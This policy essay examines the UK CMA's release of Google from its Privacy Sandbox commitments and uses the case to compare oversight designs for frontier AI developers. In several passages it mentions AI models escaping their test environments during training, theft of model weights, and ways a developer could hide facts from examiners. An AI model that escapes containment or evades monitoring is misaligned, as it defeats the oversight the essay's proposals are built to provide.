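Google dropped the prompt on 22 April 2025. IAB UK's *Privacy Sandbox to maintain current approach to third-party cookies* (2025) quotes Google's explanation, which cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry. Chrome would keep its existing settings, which already let users block third-party cookies.

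The rest took six months:

- On 7 May Google asked the CMA to release it from the commitments.
- On 13 June the CMA (2025) published a notice proposing to do so and gave the public three weeks to comment.
- By the deadline of 4 July it had received 15 responses, all of them against release.
- On 10 October Google told the CMA that it would retire several of the tools.
- On 17 October the CMA released Google, and Google announced the retirements.

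### Why the CMA released Google

The Competition Act lets the CMA release a company from its commitments if the company asks, or if the CMA has reasonable grounds for believing that its competition concerns no longer arise. Under its guidance, the CMA will generally apply the second test even when the company has asked.

The CMA reasoned that all four of its original concerns depended on Google removing the cookies. Rivals could still track users across sites, so Google would not gain an advantage by being the only company able to do so. Google might still design the new tools to favour its own advertising business, but this would do little harm because nobody needed the tools while cookies worked better. Fewer than 20% of websites had adopted one of those tools, Protected Audience auctions. Chrome's users kept the choices they had before. The early announcements no longer mattered because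 the change they had caused uncertainty about was not going to happen.

One trade association called the second argument circular, saying that the tools had stayed unimportant only because of the commitments. The CMA answered that the tools were unimportant because cookies were still available and worked better. The CMA's answer is convincing, and the retirement of Protected Audience, Topics and Attribution Reporting made it more so. But Google told the CMA about the retirements three months after the consultation closed, so respondents could not take them into account.

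### The objections

Five respondents noted that Google could change its mind again, and some pointed out that it had described its current plans without promising anything about the future. The CMA had asked for more than the public announcement, and Google said in private letters that it had no plans for material changes to Chrome's cookie settings. It also said it would not materially reduce other tracking signals in ordinary browsing, except to deal with specific privacy or security problems or new legal duties.

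The CMA thought it could rely on these statements, partly because it can fine a company for giving it false or misleading information. That power would let the CMA fine Google for lying in 2025 about its plans, but not for honestly changing them in 2027.

Other respondents thought Google could act more gradually, by steering people towards Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode, which blocks third-party cookies by default. The CMA replied that Google had no plans to do this and that Incognito accounted for less than 10% of page visits in Chrome on Android and Windows devices in the UK.

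Seven respondents wanted to keep the ban on self-preferencing in some form, and two suggested the CMA could save money by dropping the technical reviews and quarterly updates. A publisher proposed thresholds that would automatically bring the commitments back, but the CMA said it had no legal means of doing this. It also decided keeping or changing the commitments would bring no material benefit and would not justify the burden on Google, the CMA and everyone else.

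If Google caused new harm, the CMA could open another case under the 1998 Act or use its newer powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A week before the release, it had designated Google's search business under the 2024 Act, and it was investigating Google's mobile platform, which it has since designated too. Neither designation covers Chrome on desktop computers, so to set rules there the CMA would first have to make another designation or open a new case under the 1998 Act. Any commitments Google made in a new 1998 Act case would carry stronger penalties, because the CMA can now fine companies for breaking them.

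The CMA was right that the legal test is whether the concerns exist now, not whether they could ever return. But starting again would also be slow, as its critics said, because the first case took thirteen months to produce commitments, although the CMA could have used emergency orders in the meantime.

A less burdensome compromise would have been to keep only Google's duty to tell the CMA at least 60 days before restricting cookies, with no monitors or quarterly reports until Google gave that notice. The CMA could not have imposed this, because the company has to offer any change to its commitments. But the commitments still had more than two years to run, and the CMA could choose whether to release Google from them early, so it could have asked for such an offer first.

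### What has happened since

Google planned to mark the retired tools as obsolete in Chrome in January 2026 and remove them in July. In November 2025 one of its engineers, Chivukula (2025), withdrew a request for a design review at W3C, the web standards body, because of the retirements. Google kept a few of the less controversial technologies. One of them, CHIPS, lets an outside company set a cookie that works on only one website, so the company can't use it to track people across sites.

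*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how websites responded. The researchers used an automated browser to visit the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026 and record each use of the tools. Among sites where the browser had accepted cookies, the share using Protected Audience fell from about 8% to almost none. The shares using Topics and Attribution Reporting fell by only a few percentage points, and each was still more than 15% in January.

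Very few companies were behind this activity. Google had approved 265 organisations to use its restricted tools, but only 50 used any Privacy Sandbox technology in the first week and 41 in the last. A Google advertising domain, doubleclick.net, was the heaviest user in June, but by January it was using only CHIPS.

Meanwhile, at least 70% of sites in the study still had ordinary third-party cookies. *The Third-Party Cookie Phase-Out* (Salehin, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells cookie consent software, reports that Chrome still accepted them in July 2026. Safari and Firefox still block them by default, so the browsers still differ as they did when Google announced its plan.

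### Which obligations took effect

Google was under the commitments for more than three and a half years, but some of the most important ones never applied:

| Obligation or power | Did it operate? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish plans and consult the industry | Yes, from February 2022 | Google published complaints and its replies every quarter |
| Agree tests with the CMA | Yes | The main tests ran in 2024 |
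| Report to the CMA and hold regular meetings | Yes | Google's last published report covered April to June 2025 |
| Avoid self-preferencing | Yes | The monitoring trustee reported no breaches |
| Keep browser and device details available | Yes | Google moved them to a system where websites had to ask |
| Limit Google's own use of personal data | No | It depended on the removal of cookies |
| Wait 60 to 120 days before removal | No | Google never gave notice |
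| Reopen the case | Available but never used | The CMA settled matters through discussion |

The commitment on browser and device details shows that the CMA could protect rivals before Google removed any cookies. Browsers used to send every website a line of text describing the browser and the device. Advertisers could use this text to help recognise people, so Google shortened it and made websites request the missing details. The commitments required Google to answer an unlimited number of these requests. In January 2023 the CMA was satisfied that all the original information would remain available.

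The substitute was imperfect. Some companies complained that a website might lack important details when a page first loaded, which slowed the page or made it work badly. Google replied that there were two ways to fix this and that it had not broken the commitments. It also said that, as a precaution, it had first applied one stage of the change to 5% of users rather than 10%.

The CMA also read Google's important announcements before publication. Together with the ICO, it reviewed the screens that asked Chrome users about the new tools, and concluded that the screens gave people effective choices but could be improved. Competition authorities rarely attempt this kind of supervision. It worked, and neither side has reported a formal notice of concern.

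But the CMA never tested its strongest powers. Google did not have to hold back its own data while its rivals lost theirs, and the CMA did not have to decide whether to stop a launch that Google wanted. A regulator that copies the commitments can be fairly confident that the reporting and consultation will work, but it has no evidence from this case that the data limits or the standstill will.

In its October 2025 release decision, the CMA also concluded that one complaint about Protected Audience had been outside the investigation from the start, because it involved the market power of Google Ad Manager rather than Chrome. The complaint was that Ad Manager would take part in Protected Audience auctions only if it ran the final one. The CMA had listed this as a potential concern in its updates, having first raised it in January 2024, so companies had spent 21 months expecting an answer that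 the commitments could not provide.

### Whether oversight protected competition

The CMA believes it did. Its release decision says that without its oversight, Google's original plans could have weakened competition, and that the commitments made Google take account of other companies' views when developing the tools.

Publishers kept their cookies, and the tests suggest that losing them would have cut revenue per advertisement shown by about 30%, even with the new tools. The NAI (2024), an advertising trade body, said that removing cookies without an equivalent replacement would have been a significant threat to competition. Its members had an interest in saying so, but the test results support the claim.

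This counts as protection only if Google would otherwise have removed the cookies. Google promised in January 2020 to remove them within two years and was still preparing to do so in April 2024. Its statement that month that the next step depended on an agreement is the best evidence that the CMA held the plan back, because Google made it before abandoning removal, when it had no reason to invent an excuse. But the statement explains only the delay, and Google may have abandoned removal for a different reason.

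The protection also had a downside for some companies, which had spent heavily on engineering for tools that Google then retired. Two respondents told the CMA that they were now unsure about investing in anything similar. The CMA had encouraged companies to take part in the tests, and Google had offered grants to some of them. Supervision gave companies more information about the design but could not guarantee that Google would ever use the design.

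### Whether it sank a privacy improvement

The ICO had thought since 2019 that blocking third-party cookies would be good for consumers. When Google changed course in July 2024, the ICO (2024) said it was disappointed. The EFF (2024), a US digital rights group, wrote that Google had "backtracked on its privacy promise". Olejnik, a privacy researcher who had followed the project from the beginning, called the reversal "deeply troubling" in *Google won't kill third-party cookies after all*.

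Several journalists connected the outcome to regulation. According to Computer Weekly, many of the delays came from Google's efforts to satisfy marketers and the CMA. Computing's *Google abandons plan to phase out third-party cookies* suggested the regulatory delays may have been the "death blow", and *Fortune* reported the change under the headline *Google's cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite* (Meyer, 2024). These are reasonable interpretations of the timing, but the journalists had not seen Google's internal discussions.

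It is also unclear how large an improvement the replacements would have been. According to AdExchanger's *What does Google's plan to keep cookies mean for its relationship*, the ICO worried that the explanation of how Topics used people's data was not clear enough, and that someone could exploit flaws in Protected Audience to identify anonymous users. Grib and colleagues cite several studies that found similar weaknesses. For example, a company that collected a person's Topics over many weeks could sometimes recognise that person on another site. The EFF had just updated its browser extension to opt people out of the Privacy Sandbox.

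The privacy benefit would have come mainly from blocking the cookies, and the new tools would have reduced it somewhat. Google could have proposed to block the cookies without replacing them, as Apple and Mozilla did in their browsers. But that would have hurt Google's rivals even more and given the CMA a stronger case against Google.

The commitments allowed Google to improve privacy by removing third-party cookies if it could show that this would not distort competition. The tests suggested that this would be difficult to show, so the CMA probably made it harder for Google to remove the cookies. However, the CMA never refused permission, because Google never began the standstill period required before removal.

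The CMA could close its case because its competition concerns had gone, even though the other UK regulator, the ICO, had not got the privacy change it wanted. The commitments let the ICO advise on Google's plan but gave it no way to make Google carry the plan out.

### Whether the plan would have failed anyway

Google has given other reasons for keeping the cookies. In July 2025 it told the CMA that, since 2019, privacy technology had become more widely used, new AI-based safeguards had appeared, and regulations around the world had changed. These reasons are too general to explain why Google decided in April 2025 rather than a year earlier or later.

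Google's own commercial interest is a more specific explanation for why it dropped the prompt. The tests suggested that YouTube would lose revenue too. At the time of the decision, the US Justice Department also wanted a court to make Google sell Chrome (MLex, 2025). A company in that position might well avoid a change to Chrome that would hurt its advertising rivals. This is a guess about motive, and Google has not confirmed it.

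Weak demand is another possible cause. Some companies told Google in 2025 that they were cutting back on Protected Audience because it was expensive to run and few advertisers wanted it. Grib and colleagues conclude that companies had begun to move away from the tools well before Google retired them.

But their study began in June 2025, two months after Google had said the cookies would stay. By then, companies had little reason to keep paying for a replacement. Earlier research that they cite found Protected Audience on up to about 25% of websites during intensive testing, compared with about 8% when their study began. The methods may differ, but the drop would make sense if companies left because Google had changed its plan. Low adoption is therefore a good explanation for why Google retired the tools in October 2025, but a weaker one for why it gave up on removing cookies in July 2024.

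Olejnik also reports that some privacy analysts and rival companies suspect the project was always partly a way to delay change and protect Google's reputation. He does not endorse this suspicion, and no published document supports it. Google did put a great deal of engineering into the tools, and its advertising business used them more than any other company's did.

Google's own records could settle the question. They would show what its managers expected the CMA to do, how much revenue they feared losing, and when they decided. Neither Google nor the CMA has published them.

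On the public evidence, the CMA's oversight was one important reason Google had not removed the cookies by mid-2024. The delay gave companies time to run tests, which showed how much publishers stood to lose. After that, Google would have struggled to defend removal to any regulator. The evidence doesn't show that oversight alone ended the plan, and the evidence that it led Google to drop the prompt is weaker still. The case is therefore better evidence that a regulator can slow a powerful company and make it produce information than that a regulator can get a risky product launched safely.

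### When the plan ends but the power remains

Google still owns Chrome and still has the Search and YouTube data that worried its rivals in 2020. The CMA accepted in its release decision that Google still had data advantages in general, but these had stopped mattering to the case because Google was no longer taking cookies away from anyone else.

Another change shows how narrow the supervision was, even while it lasted. In December 2024 Google said that from the following February it would stop prohibiting customers of its advertising products from using fingerprinting, which identifies a device by combining small details about it, such as its software and hardware. Users can't delete a fingerprint as easily as a cookie. The ICO said in *Our response to Google's policy change on fingerprinting* (2024) that fingerprinting was not a fair way to track people and that it could now replace the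 functions of third-party cookies.

One aim of the Privacy Sandbox had been to limit fingerprinting, but the CMA noted that the new policy fell outside the commitments, which dealt with changes to Chrome. Nor could the CMA extend them to Google's plans for Android apps, because its investigation had closed when it accepted the commitments in February 2022 and the scope could not change afterwards.

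An AI regulator would have the same problem if it supervised a single planned release. After cancelling the release, the developer would still have its computers, staff and methods, and could begin a similar project the next day. If cancelling the release ended the supervision, the developer would even have a reason to cancel. Nothing suggests that Google cancelled its plan for this reason, and it retired the tools instead of bringing them back under another name.

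The CMA could accept Google's word partly because breaking it would be obvious. If Chrome began to block third-party cookies again, thousands of advertising companies would notice within hours. But only an AI developer's own staff would see it resume work on a cancelled model. A statement that the developer "has no plans" to use the model would therefore be much weaker evidence than the same words about cookies.

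### A cancelled launch leaves the model behind

When Google dropped its plan, the cookies that publishers depended on were still in place. The harm the CMA feared could come only from a change to the public's browsers, so dropping the change removed the risk.

For the 2024 tests, Chrome switched off third-party cookies for 1% of its users. In October 2025, fifteen months after Google gave up on removing the cookies, Chrome had still not restored those users' settings, although four respondents had asked Google to do so. The CMA thought 1% was too small to distort competition, and Google said it would notify the users and change the settings back.

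Cancelling an AI model's release can leave much more risk in place. Suppose a developer trains a model, finds that it is very good at breaking into computer systems, and tells its regulator that it will not release it. Criminals can no longer become customers, but the developer's engineers may still use the model to write code, and its outputs may help train the next one. A thief could also steal the weights. If the developer can't recover the cost of training from customers, it has more reason to use the model internally.

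The CMA's test for releasing commitments could still work for frontier AI if the regulator applied it to each concern separately. If the developer decided not to release the model to the public, the duties that protect customers would end. The duties on internal use and security would continue until the developer showed that nobody could run the model. A pause on public releases would not end these duties, because the models would stay on the company's computers.

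A developer could prove most clearly that it had cancelled a model by deleting every copy of the weights while a monitor checked the storage records. The monitor would also need to know which other models had learned from the cancelled one, since deleting it would not remove what they had learned. A developer may have good reasons to keep a copy, such as studying why the model became dangerous, but the model should then stay under supervision, even if the developer never intends to sell it.

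## Choosing an oversight design for frontier AI developers

A regulator has to supervise the company as well as the launch if it is to keep watching a model after the developer cancels its release. Several proposals published in the United States in 2026 would set up this kind of supervision. They differ mainly on who should check the developers: government examiners, an industry-funded body, or private firms.

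### What outsiders can see today

Frontier AI developers already give outsiders access, but only voluntarily. CFR describes access that a company grants at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

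In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Two researchers had deep access and found gaps in the monitoring. Other visits have been shorter. The policy writer Leicht complains that one developer invited evaluators in after an incident and gave them six days to investigate. A developer that expects a bad result can also refuse the next visit.

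### Resident examiners

In August 2026 ARI proposed putting government examiners inside every company that has begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would publish a safety framework covering five dangers, including cyberattacks and automated AI research. The government would check whether the company followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but they would never judge the framework itself.

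A companion piece by ARI, *The Frontier Scenario*, imagines a year at a fictional developer called Unicorn AI:

1. A team of 10 to 12 examiners moves in permanently. They can read internal test results and the records of who warned whom about a problem, but they don't approve research or product decisions.
2. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it lets staff use a new model.
3. A separate government team tests the model for up to 30 days, without its safeguards and with tests that Unicorn has never seen.
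4. The testers find that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn had thought. The lead examiner sends Unicorn a letter, and it has seven days to reply with a plan.
5. Unicorn's own framework requires it to hold the model back until it has added safeguards, which takes a few weeks.

The model would go through outside testing again before public release. If the testers find nothing in 30 days, the company can go ahead.

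The resident team is there to notice changes that a visitor would miss. In ARI's example, an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, and the lead examiner asks why.

ARI's design improves on the Google arrangement because the waiting period comes before internal use and has a fixed end. But like any pause just before internal use, it would have come too late for the OpenAI models that escaped during training or testing. Resident examiners might have spotted the weak containment earlier. The blueprint also includes an emergency power to halt development. The scenario is fiction written by a group that wants the law passed, and in it Unicorn cooperates throughout.

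### Continuous supervision, as in banking

ARI modelled its examiners on those who supervise the largest US banks. Getting regular information from a bank matters more than having a desk there, and UK bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. US nuclear inspectors do have offices at power plants, because they need to see the machinery. An AI supervisor could read most logs remotely and visit when it needed to work with a model directly.

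Large US banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors also meet managers and ask how they decided a risk was acceptable. They mostly check how well the bank finds and controls its own risks. Occasionally they investigate one subject in depth, or compare how several banks handle it.

At an AI developer, the daily figures might include how many times a model tried to leave its test environment. Supervisors could meet the safety team every week and spend a month each year checking who could copy the model's weights. They could then ask every other developer the same questions.

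Supervision differs from checking a fixed framework mainly because supervisors decide what to ask, so a company can't prepare only for a known list of questions. This discretion is especially useful for AI, which has no agreed measure of safety, but it also makes the supervisors' judgement harder for outsiders to check.

A regulator that watches each company closely can also miss dangers that arise between companies, a common criticism of bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. For example, if five developers all relied on monitoring software with the same flaw, each would look well protected until someone compared them.

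### An industry body with a government supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out how a similar body could work for AI.

Every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules. Its technical staff would write the rules and design the tests, and the government supervisor would have to approve each rule. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one itself. Other staff would audit developers from the selection of training data until after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before anyone could use them, even internally. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle, and could then appeal to the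 body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Thomas argues that such a body could move faster than a government agency and pay engineers about $1 million a year. He accepts that Congress could give an agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but says it never has.

Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, instead concludes from finance that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Thomas's plan partly meets this objection by letting the supervisor enforce the rules directly. However, he expects the supervisor to have few staff and concentrate on major violations, so the industry body would do most of the monitoring.

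### Private verifiers and auditors

In another group of proposals, the government would decide what safety results it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. These independent verification organisations would compete for developers' business. The theory is that they would understand the technology better than officials and update their methods faster.

Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A certificate would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813, which would have offered stronger protection, failed. Leicht nevertheless counts California among the states that have adopted private verifiers, perhaps through another bill.

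ARI would introduce private verifiers gradually. At first the government would do every examination. Once enough qualified firms existed, a developer would face both a government examination and one by a verifier of its choice. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each kind of danger, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Officials would still do some examinations to keep the skills they need to judge the verifiers' work.

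An independent audit doesn't need a licensing law. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how managers make safety decisions and how staff use unreleased models. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires giving auditors more private information and having them examine more of the company. The top two are not yet feasible.

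They also want audit findings to expire when the facts change. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model can't reach the internet from its test environment, and engineers rebuild the environment a week later. An annual report would then be out of date for most of the year, so the finding should lapse automatically until someone checks again.

Leicht suggests a quicker option for the United States, which is to place people from organisations such as METR inside the developers now. They would read staff messages and logs, talk to executives, and warn officials if something looked dangerous, but they would have no power to give orders. He prefers them to officials partly because they already know the companies, and partly because several agencies are fighting over who controls AI policy and an outside organisation could work for whichever agency won.

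### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the federal designs is law. The closest arrangement in operation is an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed that each company would hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month. Reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding, and Faisal reports no penalty for missing a date. Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor and agree on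 what it may see.

In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an industry body. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Congress has three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

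- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside developers and test models before internal or external use. It could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing.
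- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

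Developers don't oppose every form of outside checking. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party audits. This support doesn't show that OpenAI would also accept resident examiners, since a company may reasonably prefer a known auditor to an unpredictable government order.

### The designs beside the Google arrangement

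| Design | Binding text | Inside access | Tests | Reports | Pause | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA and Google | Google's promises, once accepted | Outside monitors with a set list of records | Google ran them to a design agreed with the CMA | Quarterly | 60 to 120 days before removing cookies | CMA release, or six years |
| Resident examiners | A law and the company's published framework | Permanent government team | Government testers use their own | Quarterly, and within four business days of a major change in automated research | Up to 30 days of testing before internal use; emergency orders | Law expires after nine years unless Congress renews it |
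| Bank-style supervision | A law with broad duties | Dedicated team that can ask for almost anything | Supervisors check the company's and repeat some | Daily to quarterly | Depends on the law | When the company falls below the threshold |
| Industry body | Rules the government approves | The body's examiners | The body's own, including for internal models | Audit findings | No use until the model passes | When the company falls below the threshold |
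| Licensed verifiers | Government safety goals or standards | Private firm, usually hired by the developer | Verifier's own | Certificate or audit report | Only if a law adds one | Depends on the law |
| Independent audits | A contract, unless a law requires audits | Deeper at higher levels of assurance | Auditor sets the criteria | Findings that expire when facts change | None | End of the contract |

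The last two designs can produce good information, but they can't stop anything without government enforcement. The CMA's supervision of Google was similar, since ING could report a suspected breach but only the CMA could act on it.

### Examiners who start to think like the company

An examiner who sees the same engineers every day may come to share their view of what is normal, and may hope to work for the company later. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator begins to serve the industry instead of the public. ARI's own scenario describes the resident team as "guests, not overseers", which is a worrying way for examiners to think of themselves.

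Bank supervisors can protect their independence by rotating staff between banks at least every five years, barring people from joining a bank they have just supervised, and having colleagues review their work. ARI adopts rotation and limits on changing jobs. Its separate testing team also helps, because testers who have never met the company's engineers may still find a problem if the residents become too trusting.

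ARI also wants examiners who know a company well enough to notice a rushed evaluation, and rotation makes that harder. A regulator could replace a few examiners at a time rather than the whole team, so that someone always remembers how the company used to work.

Private evaluators face the same danger, and many already know the developers' safety staff. Leicht replies that evaluators could be tougher once the government guaranteed their access. That would ease the fear of losing access, but an evaluator might still want a job at the company or be reluctant to upset friends there. Leicht accepts that someone in government would have to oversee the evaluators.

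### Companies that choose or pay their checkers

CFR compares this problem to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and a strict agency risked losing the customer. An AI developer that could choose among five licensed verifiers could also drop a strict one, as it can drop the auditor it hires under the White House accord.

ARI would weaken that power by sending developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limiting the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer. The size of the limit matters because there are few customers. If no developer could provide more than 20% of a verifier's income, the verifier would need at least five customers, which might be most of the frontier industry. Having the government assign one of the two verifiers is a simpler protection.

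Thomas would fund his industry body with a charge on companies that supply computing, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No developer could then threaten to withhold its fee. Developers would still elect some of the board, so he wants independent members to outnumber theirs by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. CFR warns that a public majority may not be enough, because independent members can also develop conflicts of interest.

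AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that approved a careless developer would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to inspect properly. This works well for ordinary accidents but less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. If an insurer with $20 billion approved a careless developer that then caused a disaster costing $1 trillion, it would cover at most 2% of the damage.

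### Officials who misuse their discretion

A supervisor with broad powers could punish a company for its politics, and the events of 2026 have made this more than a theoretical concern in the United States. Leicht's plan offers the least protection against this. He would let the White House phone a developer and ask it to admit evaluators, even without a law. He calls this objectionable but thinks it is better than waiting for Congress.

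ARI would limit emergency orders instead. Only named senior officials could issue one, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant an extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also end if the court failed to rule within a fixed period. A company could lose a few days or weeks to a bad order, but officials would have to defend the order under public law rather than in a private call.

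Thomas points out that a US president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He would protect the industry body by letting only its own board remove members, who would serve overlapping terms of more than four years. But the government supervisor could still veto new members and would have to approve the budget, so a hostile administration would need longer to take control of the body but might still succeed.

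Written standards and appeals protect companies better than any particular choice of regulator. They should still leave examiners some discretion, because an examiner who can ask only the questions in the rulebook will miss anything the rule-writers didn't foresee. A legislature could give supervisors wide freedom to investigate and much less freedom to punish.

### Secrets in one place

CFR notes that a body with access to every unreleased frontier model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. FINRA's example offers little guidance on this risk, because its examinations don't produce national security secrets.

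ARI's structure would spread some of this risk. Each resident team would know one company well, but the specialist testers would see the same dangerous abilities at every company, so they would need the strictest controls. CFR recommends deciding in advance who can see what: the public gets overall ratings, the developer gets its detailed findings, and only people with security clearance see the most dangerous abilities.

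Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises, and using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share. The summaries could help protect trade secrets, but the auditors would have to check that the summaries hadn't left out information they needed.

### Supervisors who see what the company shows them

Even a large team of examiners can't read everything at a frontier developer. The examiners will depend on the developer's staff to find and explain documents, and a company with something to hide can truthfully answer a narrower question than the one the examiners meant to ask.

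ARI has two useful replies. The law would protect employees who reported violations, and each quarter examiners would make their own estimate of how much of its AI research the company had automated, then compare it with the company's figure. ARI calls this a double-blind test, but that overstates the examiners' independence, because they would work from the company's records. If those records omitted a secret computing cluster, both estimates would be wrong in the same way. Electricity bills and chip invoices would be a better check because other companies hold copies.

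Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that only their highest level of assurance could rule out serious deception by the company, and that nobody can yet achieve it. This limit applies to resident examiners as much as to auditors. Having examiners there every day makes a deception harder to maintain, since more people would have to take part for longer, but not impossible.

### One project or the whole company

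A legislator first has to decide whether oversight should cover one project or the whole company. A negotiated arrangement for one project is enough if the danger comes from a single change the company hasn't made yet, if cancelling that change would remove the danger, and if outsiders would notice the company resuming it. Google's plan to remove cookies met all three conditions.

Some AI projects would also leave existing services unchanged if the developer abandoned them. Suppose a developer already sells a model and wants to connect it to the software that hospitals use for prescriptions. It could agree with a regulator on tests, a monitor and a waiting period. If the developer dropped the project, the hospitals would carry on as before. The monitor could leave, and the project would give no reason to supervise the rest of the company.

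The developer's next frontier model would not meet the first two conditions, because the danger begins during training and can remain even if the developer cancels the release. It would probably not meet the third, because outsiders can't see internal use. Negotiating separately over each model would also be too slow, since the CMA needed thirteen months to reach one agreement.

Companies that train such models therefore need standing supervision, with duties that begin when they cross a threshold set by law. The best current design uses government examiners backed by a separate testing team, because the people who judge the evidence don't depend on the developer for their income. Private verifiers could add staff and specialist knowledge, but they shouldn't have the final say on whether a model is safe enough.

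A country with few developers of its own has fewer options. A UK regulator couldn't simply move examiners into an office in San Francisco. It could make access or evidence a condition of selling a model in the UK, or accept tests by a US supervisor it trusted. Thomas reports that Google has proposed a system of the second kind, in which each country tests its own companies' models and other countries recognise the results.

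Standing supervision would also take time to build. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, would grow about sixfold over those 18 months if it kept doubling every seven months.

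A legislature could use negotiated commitments in the period before permanent duties take effect, provided it first gave a regulator the power to make them binding. The commitments could be limited to access for examiners, notice before the company uses a model internally, and prompt reports when a model escapes its controls. They should apply to every frontier model the company trains and remain in force until the permanent duties replace them.
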